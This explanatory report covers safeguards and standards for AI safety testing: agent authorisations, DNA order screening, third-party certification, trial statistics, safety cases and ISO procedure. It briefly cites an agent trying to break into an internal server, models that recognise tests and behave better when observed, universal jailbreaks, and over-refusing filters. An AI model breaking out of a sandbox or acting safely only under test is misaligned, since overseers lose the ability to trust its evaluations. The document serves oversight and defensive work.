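| Authority | The hospital's head of IT signs a permission that lists the three servers and expires at 06:00 |
| Targets | The agent may contact only the three servers, which must prove their identity with a digital certificate as well as an address |
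| Exclusions | Suppliers, staff accounts and every other system are out of scope, even if a listed server can reach them |
| Internet | None. Tools come from a read-only copy that staff prepare beforehand |
| Free actions | Scanning, reading settings, and demonstrating a flaw without changing data |
| Actions needing approval | Restarting a service, creating an account, changing or deleting data |
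| Forbidden actions | Copying patient records, or trying a discovered password on any other system |
| Credentials | Each agent has its own, which lasts one hour and cannot outlive the permission |
| Approval | The duty engineer answers each request by name. No answer within 15 minutes means no |
| Dead ends | The agent reports what it could not do and moves on |
| Alarm | Any attempt to contact another system cuts the connection until a person restores it |
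| Logs | A separate machine records every command, and the agent cannot write to it |

An AI agent testing a hospital's security finds a password for the hospital's backup supplier in a settings file. The agent may report the password but not try it, and the firewall cuts the connection if it tries. The hospital therefore doesn't learn from this test whether the password works, although a real attacker would find out in seconds. The hospital can change the password anyway, or ask the supplier to agree to a wider test.

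At three o'clock the agent suspects a flaw that it can confirm only by restarting a service. The engineer is asleep, so the agent waits 15 minutes and then records the flaw as unconfirmed. A restart might have interrupted a ward's access to its records, and confirming the flaw can wait until the next evening.

The firewall and the credentials would enforce most of these limits whatever the agent decided to do. They can't enforce the rule on free actions, because an attack that only demonstrates a flaw may use the same permitted connection as one that corrupts a database. To guard against that risk, the hospital would have to test copies of the servers, even though the copies may lack a flaw that the originals have.

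## The screening of synthetic DNA orders

Screening synthetic DNA orders is a biosecurity checkpoint somewhat like an agent's firewall. Someone who has persuaded an AI model to explain how to make a dangerous virus still needs the virus's genes, and one way to get them is to order custom synthetic DNA from a company. Many of these companies check orders for dangerous sequences before shipping them. Their rules are meant to stop a few criminals without delaying the universities and drug companies that buy DNA to develop vaccines and other useful products.

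### From order to shipment

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, each written as one of four letters. If a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,000 letters, the supplier's software slides a window along the sequence and compares the letters inside it with a database. A sequence of n letters contains n − w + 1 windows of length w, so a 200-letter window gives 801 comparisons. The software can flag the order if any window closely matches an entry in the database.

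Such a match is almost never a coincidence, because there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of fifty letters, far more than any database holds. False alarms happen mainly because related organisms share genes, so a gene from a harmless bacterium may closely resemble one from a dangerous relative.

A person therefore has to look at the flagged order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a code of conduct that one industry group adopted in 2009. Under the code, software compared each order with GenBank, a public database of known DNA sequences, and an expert determined the closest match. If that match was worrying, the supplier investigated the customer before making the DNA. After such an investigation, a supplier can ship, delay or refuse the order.

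Because a flag leads to a review instead of an immediate refusal, the software can flag orders fairly readily. If it flags 5 percent of harmless orders and reviewers wrongly refuse 1 percent of those, the supplier refuses only one harmless order in 2,000, although many more arrive late. Reviewers' mistakes also let some dangerous orders through. If the software flags 97 percent of dangerous orders and reviewers mistakenly approve 5 percent of those, the supplier stops about 92 percent of dangerous orders.

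The drawback is the cost of the experts, which Epstein and colleagues say became harder to bear as the price of DNA fell. With invented figures again, if a review costs $50 and the software flags one order in twenty, expert review adds an average of $2.50 to the cost of an order. That is a quarter of the profit on a $100 order that earns $10, and half of the profit if the price and the profit both halve.

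In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, tried to remove this cost by proposing to compare orders automatically with a list of worrying sequences, without human analysis. This would have been faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Critics said it was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. That November they and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which published a common screening protocol.

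Real figures for the share of orders flagged or refused, and for the delay screening causes, are commercially sensitive. Publishing a refusal rate might also show criminals how strict a supplier is.

### The written rules

Mehta and Hopkins (2026) say in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the IGSC's protocol gave suppliers common rules on what counts as a match, when to investigate further and which records to keep. IGSC members attest that they follow the protocol. Any manufacturer, member or not, can adopt ISO 20688-2:2024, *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 2*.

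ISO 20688-2 is mainly a quality standard, with long sections on purity, yield and accuracy. It covers double-stranded DNA up to ten million base pairs long. Its clause on biosafety and biosecurity includes a provision on a mechanism for screening DNA sequences, and another clause covers managing biological risks. An annex gives an example of how to rank DNA products by risk, but ISO labels it informative, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

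In June 2026 ISO registered a preliminary project for a third part on screening. The title of ISO's *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 3* (2026) refers to "screening requirements", but its scope describes implementation guidance and recommended approaches. ISO's documents distinguish between the two, using "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation.

| Rule | Whom it applies to | How it is enforced |
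|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol (2009, since revised) | Members | Members' own attestation |
| ISO 20688-2 (2024) | Manufacturers that adopt it | Voluntary, unless a contract or law cites it |
| UK screening guidance (2024) | Suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| US policy (November 2026) | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Government testing and loss of funding |
| Proposed EU Biotech Act | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits, and penalties of up to 5 percent of global revenue |

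The British guidance covers both the sequence and the customer, and resembles the voluntary guidance that the US health department issued in 2023. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt its law in 2027.

### The American rules after May 2025

In 2024 the White House required researchers with federal life sciences funding to spend it only with suppliers that followed its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the timetable. From April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides and verify the customers behind flagged orders. From 13 October 2026, the minimum length was to fall to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers were also to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a listed organism.

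In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy 78 letters of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000. The fragment was harmless by itself. Suppliers did not screen such short pieces at the time because of the risk of false alarms. A minimum length for screening of 50 letters would have covered the order, but a minimum of 200 would still have missed it.

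On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026, US Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote that more than 400 days had passed and that it was unclear whether a new version existed. On 2 October, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that in eleven days suppliers would have to start recognising sequences by their function, without the guidance officials had promised.

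The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, sets out the main duties:

- Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a screener that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
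- Verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. After a violation, a researcher can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties are a strong incentive to comply, but they could also lead a cautious university to forbid purchases that the policy allows. Direct reporting has drawbacks, since flags are often false alarms and customers care about the confidentiality of their designs.

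*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, says that biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought a determined buyer could still get around the minimum length, and expected much more work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule on benchtop machines covers only new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

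### Testing the software with redesigned proteins

Screening that looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences can miss a harmful protein whose sequence is unfamiliar, and AI makes this problem worse. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes. An AI design tool can therefore propose a protein that may work like a known toxin without closely resembling it in sequence.

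In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI tools to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tested whether four commercial screening systems would detect them, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of variants passed undetected in the test, which took place entirely on computers.

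The researchers and the screening companies then updated the tools and repeated the test. Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec, reports that the updated tools caught 97 percent of the sequences most likely to be dangerous. This result can't be compared directly with the first test, where the thousands missed came from all the variants. The narrower group is more useful because many redesigned proteins would probably not work, and failing to catch a toxin that doesn't work does no harm.

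Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many variants in either group would have worked. The abstract by Wittmann and colleagues also gives no figure for false alarms. The 97 percent shows better detection, but a program that flagged every order would have caught 100 percent, so the figure doesn't show whether the updates improved selectivity. A supplier would need to know how many more harmless orders its experts would have to review.

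Rules based on similarity can also cover sequences that pose little risk. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without permission and extended the ban to viruses with more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. Epstein and colleagues note that the ban arguably covered vaccinia, the virus used as the smallpox vaccine. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that matched the definition but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

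### What AI standards could borrow

The 2024 framework allowed each supplier to choose its own screening software, so two suppliers could both claim to comply while catching very different orders. Under the new policy, NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. AI developers have the same problem when each picks its own refusal test. A shared test should include harmless orders as well as dangerous ones to check that legitimate requests get through, just as tests of child-resistant medicine bottles include adults to check that they can open them.

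The 2025 study is also a good model for publishing a weakness. Screening companies had released their fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, want disclosure limited further so that a criminal can't easily work out which suppliers might let an order through. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

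These aims conflict if checking them requires publishing each supplier's results. NIST could instead publish industry-wide figures, such as the share of orders flagged, the share refused and the typical delay, and send each supplier its own test results privately. Officials could then see whether screening was hurting legitimate research without revealing which supplier was weakest.

A standard is easier to keep current if the parts likely to change are kept outside it. ISO published 20688-2 nineteen months before the study on redesigned proteins appeared. A committee can't revise an international standard each time a new design tool comes out, but the standard can require suppliers to pass the latest version of a test that another body maintains. Maintaining the test takes money, and NIST's duties under the American policy depend on available funding.

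Suppliers that do not screen orders are the hardest problem. Monrad and colleagues propose that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen, and that 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screen and 90 percent of those do it well, a criminal who picked a supplier at random would face an effective check 72 percent of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid checks entirely. The 72 percent figure understates the deterrent, though, because a flagged order may lead the FBI to visit the customer.

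The American policy leaves such gaps even within the United States. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of the US customer base. Suppliers may screen everyone because it is simpler than running two systems, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to screen. Bipartisan bills in Congress would close this gap. Many heads of AI companies signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, which was easy for them to request because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost.

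The US government can influence foreign suppliers through access to the American market, which accounts for 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think that mandatory American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there. China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers but no national screening policy, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, nevertheless belong to the IGSC. AI developers also compete internationally, so a standard for models could likewise make access to a large market depend on compliance.

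### Where the comparison fails

A DNA order is a discrete physical product. The supplier receives the exact sequence, can hold the package until an expert has reviewed the order, and ships it to an address. A chatbot's answer reaches the user in seconds and can be copied for free. Two days of review might add little to the wait for an order that takes a week to make, but the same delay would make a chatbot useless.

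A DNA sequence is also more clearly defined than an AI model's output. It is a string of four letters in a fixed order, so software can measure how closely it matches another sequence. An AI model can give the same dangerous instructions in any language or wording, or spread them across several answers that each look harmless. Redesigned proteins have narrowed this difference, because suppliers now have to judge what a sequence does, much as an AI classifier has to judge what a text would help someone do.

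An attacker can also test an AI filter thousands of times at little expense, whereas each test of a DNA supplier requires paying for an order and risks a report to the authorities. An old benchtop DNA synthesizer is the nearest equivalent of an open-weight model, because nobody can impose outside screening on either one. But a synthesizer wears out and needs supplies, while a downloaded model can be copied indefinitely.

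DNA screening can nonetheless help AI developers preserve safe capabilities, because it lowers H in the expected-loss rule. If screening stopped 90 percent of the orders an attacker needed, the expected harm from a dangerous answer would fall to a tenth. A developer that had been blocking virology requests when the odds of misuse exceeded one in a thousand could then raise that threshold to one in a hundred, and would wrongly refuse fewer biologists. Screening helps only with dangers that depend on a screened order, so it does nothing about chemical weapons. Gronvall also notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

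## Testing and certifying that a standard is met

Under the American DNA policy, NIST will test screening software with simulated attacks instead of relying on the supplier's claim that it works. A standard for AI models needs a similar check. A 1 percent limit on false blocks means little if the company that built the filter also chooses the test requests, counts the blocks and publishes only the total.

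### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, auditing or certification that shows a standard is met. In a self-declaration, a company checks itself and states that it complies, as members of the gene synthesis consortium do. This is quick and cheap, but the company has an interest in passing. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks the supplier, as the US Department of Defense can when it writes a standard into a contract. A hospital that buys a few chatbot subscriptions has neither the staff nor the bargaining power to do this. In a third-party assessment, an organisation independent of both checks the supplier and may issue a certificate that any customer can use.

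Companies usually pay the third parties that assess them, so a lenient assessor may attract more business. Accreditation partly remedies this, because an accreditation body checks that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial, and can withdraw its approval. Testing laboratories normally follow the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, and accreditors can have several laboratories measure the same sample to see whether their results agree.

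An accreditor for AI testing could test laboratories on prepared models, some with planted weaknesses and some without. A laboratory would fail if it missed most of the weaknesses or reported weaknesses in every model. Nobody has settled who would set such requirements, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would define auditors' qualifications, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

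Companies already hire outside testers. Anthropic, for example, hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1. The resulting report is useful evidence but not a certificate, because no agreed standard specified how long the testing had to last or what result counted as a pass.

### Certified processes and tested products

To certify a management system, an auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor might confirm that the company assessed the risk of misuse before a release and followed up on earlier mistakes. The auditor could do all this without sending the model any dangerous requests, whereas a product tester sends them and tallies the model's responses.

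A management certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly checks. It stays valid when the company releases a new model, but a buyer can learn little about that model from it. A buyer can learn much more about one version from a product test, though the result may be out of date as soon as the company changes that version.

Auditing the process is also harder for frontier AI than for most products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address systems built for one task. Risk management normally starts with a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, methods for anticipating its misuse are immature, and most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. An auditor can confirm that a company has such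 a list but has no agreed list to compare it with.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three kinds: those where scientists disagree about the right method, those where new AI practices conflict with established risk management, and those where companies fail to carry out a method that everyone accepts. Certification is best suited to the third kind, because a certificate that a company followed a method proves very little if nobody knows whether the method works.

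### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers send n harmful requests to a service and it gives useful help with none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit for p, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

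p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With no failures in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. To support a limit of 0.01 percent, they need 30,000 clean trials. Each failure raises the limit:

| Failures observed | Upper limit on the rate | With 300 trials | With 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0 percent | 0.010 percent |
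| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6 percent | 0.016 percent |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1 percent | 0.021 percent |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 3.1 percent | 0.031 percent |

A small test that allows no failures will reject many good products. A service with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent, one-fifth of a 1 percent limit, would get through 300 trials without a failure only 55 percent of the time. If the standard instead required 1,000 trials and allowed up to four failures, the same service would pass about 95 percent of the time, and a service with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would pass only about 3 percent of the time. The larger test costs more but is less likely to keep a safe model off the market by chance. Makers of medicine bottles had the same fear about testing their products with adult panels.

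### Why attackers break the rule of three

The rule holds only if every trial has the same chance of failure and one result doesn't affect the next. Attackers violate both conditions. If a filter fails on one wording in 10,000, testers who try 300 random wordings have a 97 percent chance of finding nothing. An attacker who works out the weak wording can use it every time and post it online for others. Running 30,000 automated variations of one attack also doesn't amount to 30,000 independent trials, since a filter that stops the original will probably stop most of the variations.

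Counting attackers instead of requests recovers some independence between trials. About 183 people actively attacked Anthropic's 2025 prototype classifiers, and none found a method that qualified as a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1.6 percent of similar attackers would find one. This estimate holds only for people with the same skills who spend about as long on it, and only until somebody publishes a method that works.

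A standard should require testers to report the effort behind a result as well as the success rate. A useful report would state how many teams tried to break the safeguards, how skilled they were, which tools they had, and how many hours passed before the first universal jailbreak. A developer that fixed the flaw would have to start counting the hours again from zero.

Proof would be better than sampling, but it isn't available for models of this kind. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the main methods. Testing gives no formal guarantee, and there is often no good measure of how much of a system's possible behaviour the tests have covered. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a certain property, gives a guarantee but scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend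 on meaning, such as "never helps a poisoner". Monitoring a system in use avoids some of these problems, but an operator who sees a suspicious request may never learn what the user wanted.

### Sampling legitimate work by profession

The rule of three fits false blocks better, because a virologist asking about a vaccine isn't searching for wording that the filter will refuse. But a fair sample is hard to get. If one request in a thousand comes from a virologist, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about three of their requests. Testers therefore need a separate sample of about 300 requests from each profession to support a 1 percent limit.

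Testers could recruit specialists through hospitals, universities and professional societies, and ask each for a request taken from their recent work. After the specialist removes patients' names and trade secrets, a second specialist confirms that the request is legitimate. The testers then send it through an ordinary customer account, and the first specialist judges whether the answer was good enough to use.

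It also matters how many people the requests come from. One person's requests tend to resemble each other, so 300 requests from three virologists hold much less information than one request each from 300. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent requests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the total number of requests, m is the number from each person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0.1, 300 requests from three people count as about 28 independent ones, and a clean result would support a limit of about 11 percent instead of 1 percent. If 30 people send the 300 requests, they count as about 158 independent ones, and the limit falls to about 1.9 percent.

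Companies already have customer logs, but requests drawn from them make a strict service look more permissive than it is, because people soon stop asking about subjects it refuses to discuss. Laboratory notebooks and specialists' questions to colleagues would show what the specialists wanted to ask. Covering ten professions this way could require up to 3,000 specialists, which is a heavy burden for a small developer. An accredited laboratory could collect the sample once, keep it secret, and use it to test every company's service.

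### Safety cases and affirmative safety

Some limits are too strict to confirm by counting failures. *Affirmative safety* (2024) mentions that designers of American nuclear reactors must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, confirming this by observation alone would take 30,000 years of accident-free operation. Reactor engineers instead work out how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and calculate how likely those failures are to combine into an accident.

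A safety case is the written argument that connects such evidence to a conclusion. The developer claims a level of safety for a specific system under specific conditions, then breaks that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine.

*Affirmative safety* proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to present such an argument before they build or release a system. A regulator would name the dangers and set a maximum probability for each, such as 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. The developer would then have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. If the evidence is missing or unconvincing, the model stays off the market, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

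The paper describes three kinds of technical evidence:

- **Behaviour:** what the model does when experts test and attack it.
- **Cognition:** what the model's internal workings reveal about how it reaches its answers.
- **Development:** whether the training method itself guarantees certain properties.

A developer would also submit evidence about its organisation, such as its information security and its plans for emergencies.

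A record without disasters is weak evidence in a safety case. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and Feynman argued that the damage was a warning because nobody fully understood it. OpenAI had a comparable warning in May 2026, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break into the internal software server. A safety case written in June should have treated that attempt as evidence against the sandbox, even though no harm followed.

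The proposed limits need more detail before a standard could adopt them. The figure of 1 in 100,000 doesn't specify a time period. If 20 companies each ran that risk every year for ten years, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 500. The example limits also cap only harm, so a developer could satisfy them by releasing a model that refuses nearly everything. A standard meant to preserve safe capabilities would also require the developer to claim, in the same document, that false blocks stay below a stated rate in each profession, and to support that claim with evidence from the kind of sample described earlier.

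### A short safety case and its weakest step

In a hypothetical safety case for a chat service, the developer might claim that the service has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance in any year of causing an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened. The developer supports this claim with four estimates.

| Step | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers who try the service each year | At most 5 | Police estimates, suspended accounts |
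| Share who get useful help | At most 1 in 100 | 300 skilled testers worked separately for a week each, and all failed |
| Share of those helped who would then cause an epidemic, if no DNA supplier screened orders | At most 1 in 1,000 | Laboratory studies, expert judgement |
| Share of those whom DNA screening fails to stop | At most 1 in 10 | Government tests of suppliers |

Multiplying the four gives 5 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000, which is below the limit.

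The second step is the weakest. The arithmetic is correct for people like the testers, but the developer has assumed that attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers and that they work separately. If one attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, all five may get help, which would raise the risk a hundredfold to 1 in 2,000. The third step also rests partly on guesswork, but if an expert's estimate is ten times too low, the total risk is only ten times higher than calculated, and the estimate is unlikely to change overnight.

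The developer could repair the argument by showing how quickly it finds and closes a published jailbreak, or by adding a safeguard that the same jailbreak wouldn't defeat. The developer can also learn from this kind of review where more work would help. For example, blocking more of the virologists' ordinary questions would do little about a jailbreak that gets past the filter.

### Models that recognise tests

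Even a large, well-designed sample misleads if the model behaves differently when tested. *Affirmative safety* cites evidence from as early as 2024 that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test environment, and AISI has suggested that GPT-6 Astra may have done so in its supply chain simulation. If a model is careful only when it detects a test, 30,000 clean trials are no more informative than 300, because none of them measures how it behaves with customers.

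The paper suggests testing whether developers' tools can detect this deception. An examiner would prepare perhaps 100 models that give identical answers to a chosen set of questions. Some would follow the developer's instructions generally, and others only when they appear to be under observation. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone. According to the paper, no research known in 2024 on models' internal mechanisms could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Passing this test would be a reasonable condition for using evidence from such research in a safety case.

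Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests. An AI company could relax its filter for accounts it knows belong to a testing laboratory, which would make false blocks look rarer than they are. Testers can guard against this by opening some ordinary accounts that the company can't trace to them.

### Results that change with the set-up

A model's score also depends on the tools testers give it and the effort they put in. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, testers who allow one attempt will usually report a failure, while those who allow 50 have a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Both reports can be accurate, but a certifier can't compare them without knowing the number of attempts.

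OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a report on a frontier model should disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the software that ran the test, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Disclosing this would take testers little extra work, since they need the same information to run the test.

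Governments have reached similar conclusions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for third-party evaluators. Under this guidance, evaluators should define what they want to find out before choosing a benchmark, use comparable settings and scoring, refine over several rounds how they draw out the model's abilities, and keep proper logs.

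Missed misuse and false blocks of legitimate requests need different tests. To measure missed misuse, testers should try as hard as a determined attacker would to get prohibited help. They should measure false blocks by using the service as a busy professional does, because a chemist who needs ten rewordings to get an answer has lost much of the service's value.

Members of the network have also published separate advice. Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems as well as the models inside them. Canada's recommends disclosing the purpose and method of tests but withholding dangerous questions and details of jailbreaks. Outsiders therefore can't fully repeat the most sensitive tests, which makes the competence of accredited laboratories more important. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to identify which results would change a decision and to start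 with light testing. Following this advice, a certifier could run a short test on every model and reserve weeks of expert attacks for those that show dangerous ability.

### Models that change after certification

Unlike a bottle cap, an AI system can change within months of passing a test. The company may retrain the model, give it new tools or move a filter's cut-off, and the test result may then no longer apply. Medical regulators face a version of this problem, and *Science of Safe AI* identifies a need for statistical methods that would let developers retrain medical models on new patient data without weakening the evaluation.

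Repeating every test after every change would delay repairs. A standard could instead require different tests for different changes. If a company tightens a filter to stop a new jailbreak, it should be free to act immediately and measure the extra false blocks within, say, a week. If it loosens the filter or gives an agent more access, it should test for missed misuse before customers get the new version. Retraining can change both error rates, so it should require both tests. The process certificate is useful here because an auditor can check whether the company has followed these rules between tests.

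A customer also needs to know whether the version in use is the one that passed. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), an American non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced that it would host TRACE, a specification for recording which software ran and which policies applied. The computer's hardware authenticates each record, and others can verify it cryptographically. If the record included a fingerprint of the certified model and its filters, a customer could detect a substitution but could not tell from the record whether the certified version was safe.

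### The Appia Foundation

Most AI standards describe duties in terms too general to test. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation to write criteria that assessors can apply. Its thirteen initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard. Appia plans two layers of free public specifications, one stating what international standards and other rules require, and the other explaining how to assess compliance. Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member that tests and certifies products, says the specifications will define what an assessor is examining, who is responsible for each part, and what counts as good enough.

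The specifications will be modular, so each organization would show that its own part of a system meets the relevant criteria. A recruitment tool, for example, may combine one company's language model with another's software, and an employer may then adjust the settings. The employer could reuse the model developer's evidence instead of repeating the tests, which Appia calls evidence pass-through.

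Reusing earlier test results could avoid much duplicated testing, and small firms would benefit most. But evidence about a model alone may not hold once a company connects it to new tools, such as a biological design program. A filter's false-block rate among office workers is also weak evidence of its effect in a toxicology laboratory. The certification criteria would need to specify which results carry over to a new setting and which tests the next company must repeat.

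Appia Foundation describes conformity as "a technical result, not a legal status", so each law would still determine whether the evidence is enough. Appia leaves open whether it will run certification schemes itself. Nemko Digital said the detailed specifications were due in August 2026, but Appia does not appear to have published them by early December.

Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* points out that Appia's founders are writing rules that they will have to follow. The founders also include assessors who would sell the tests and an insurer that would benefit from certifiable systems. Public specifications and working groups open to every member make it harder for one company to control the standard, and Appia plans an advisory board with academics, governments and civil society. None of these measures gives a vote to people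 whose legitimate work a filter interrupts, such as toxicologists, or to those an attack would harm. The members' commercial interests also conflict, since developers want easy tests while an insurer loses money if a certificate proves worthless.

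## What the established standards bodies can contribute

The Appia Foundation plans to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can check, but those standards have to exist first. Most come from organisations whose members represent countries, not companies. The main one for AI is SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 countries as participating members and 25 as observers. Toxicologists and victims of cyberattacks have no vote there either, but the rules make each country's standards body responsible for considering all relevant interests at home.

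### From proposal to published standard

SC 42 starts work on a standard when someone, usually a national standards body, proposes it and enough members agree. The ISO/IEC directives (2026) set out the steps, and the *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023) adds procedures specific to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
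| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | Members comment on successive drafts until the chair finds a consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote, including those outside the committee | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, which nobody may change on technical points | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

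To pass the enquiry and approval votes, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions don't count, nor do votes against that lack technical comments. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, and 10 other countries vote, 8 for and 2 against. The draft has the support of 70 percent of the participating members, but it fails because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5 percent, are against it.

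Consensus at the committee stage means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair decides whether there is consensus, and a determined opponent has no veto. Still, the easiest way for delegations to settle a disagreement about a number is to remove it from the draft. If some want a 1 percent limit on false blocks and others want 10 percent, they can all vote to require "appropriate measures" instead.

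Companies have no vote, but their employees can serve as experts. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who make or use AI standards, and some said large technology companies place experts in several national committees at once. Because each country has one vote, a company can influence several votes this way. One interviewee compared company representatives who work on standards 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours a week.

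### Two years of drafting and six doublings

Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. ISO's directives require a project to be cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year.

One measure of AI progress is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete. If that length doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold during an 18-month standards project, 64-fold during a two-year project, and 512-fold during a three-year project. A test made of one-hour tasks might be hard for the best model when the committee starts work. Two years later, there would be models that can finish 64-hour tasks, and nearly all of them would get full marks on the test.

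Writing standards faster would have a limited benefit, because the default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks, during which task length would grow about 4.5-fold. But some parts of a standard, such as a definition of "false block" or a rule about who signs a test report, could last for many years.

ISO and IEC also publish other kinds of document, which need fewer steps:

- **Technical specification:** A committee can use this for a subject that is still developing. It may contain requirements, skips the enquiry, and needs two-thirds of the participating members that vote in an eight-week ballot.
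- **Publicly available specification:** This is for an urgent need in the market. It may also contain requirements but needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, and it expires after six years at most. A committee can use it to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published.
- **Technical report:** This also needs a simple majority, but it can only inform.

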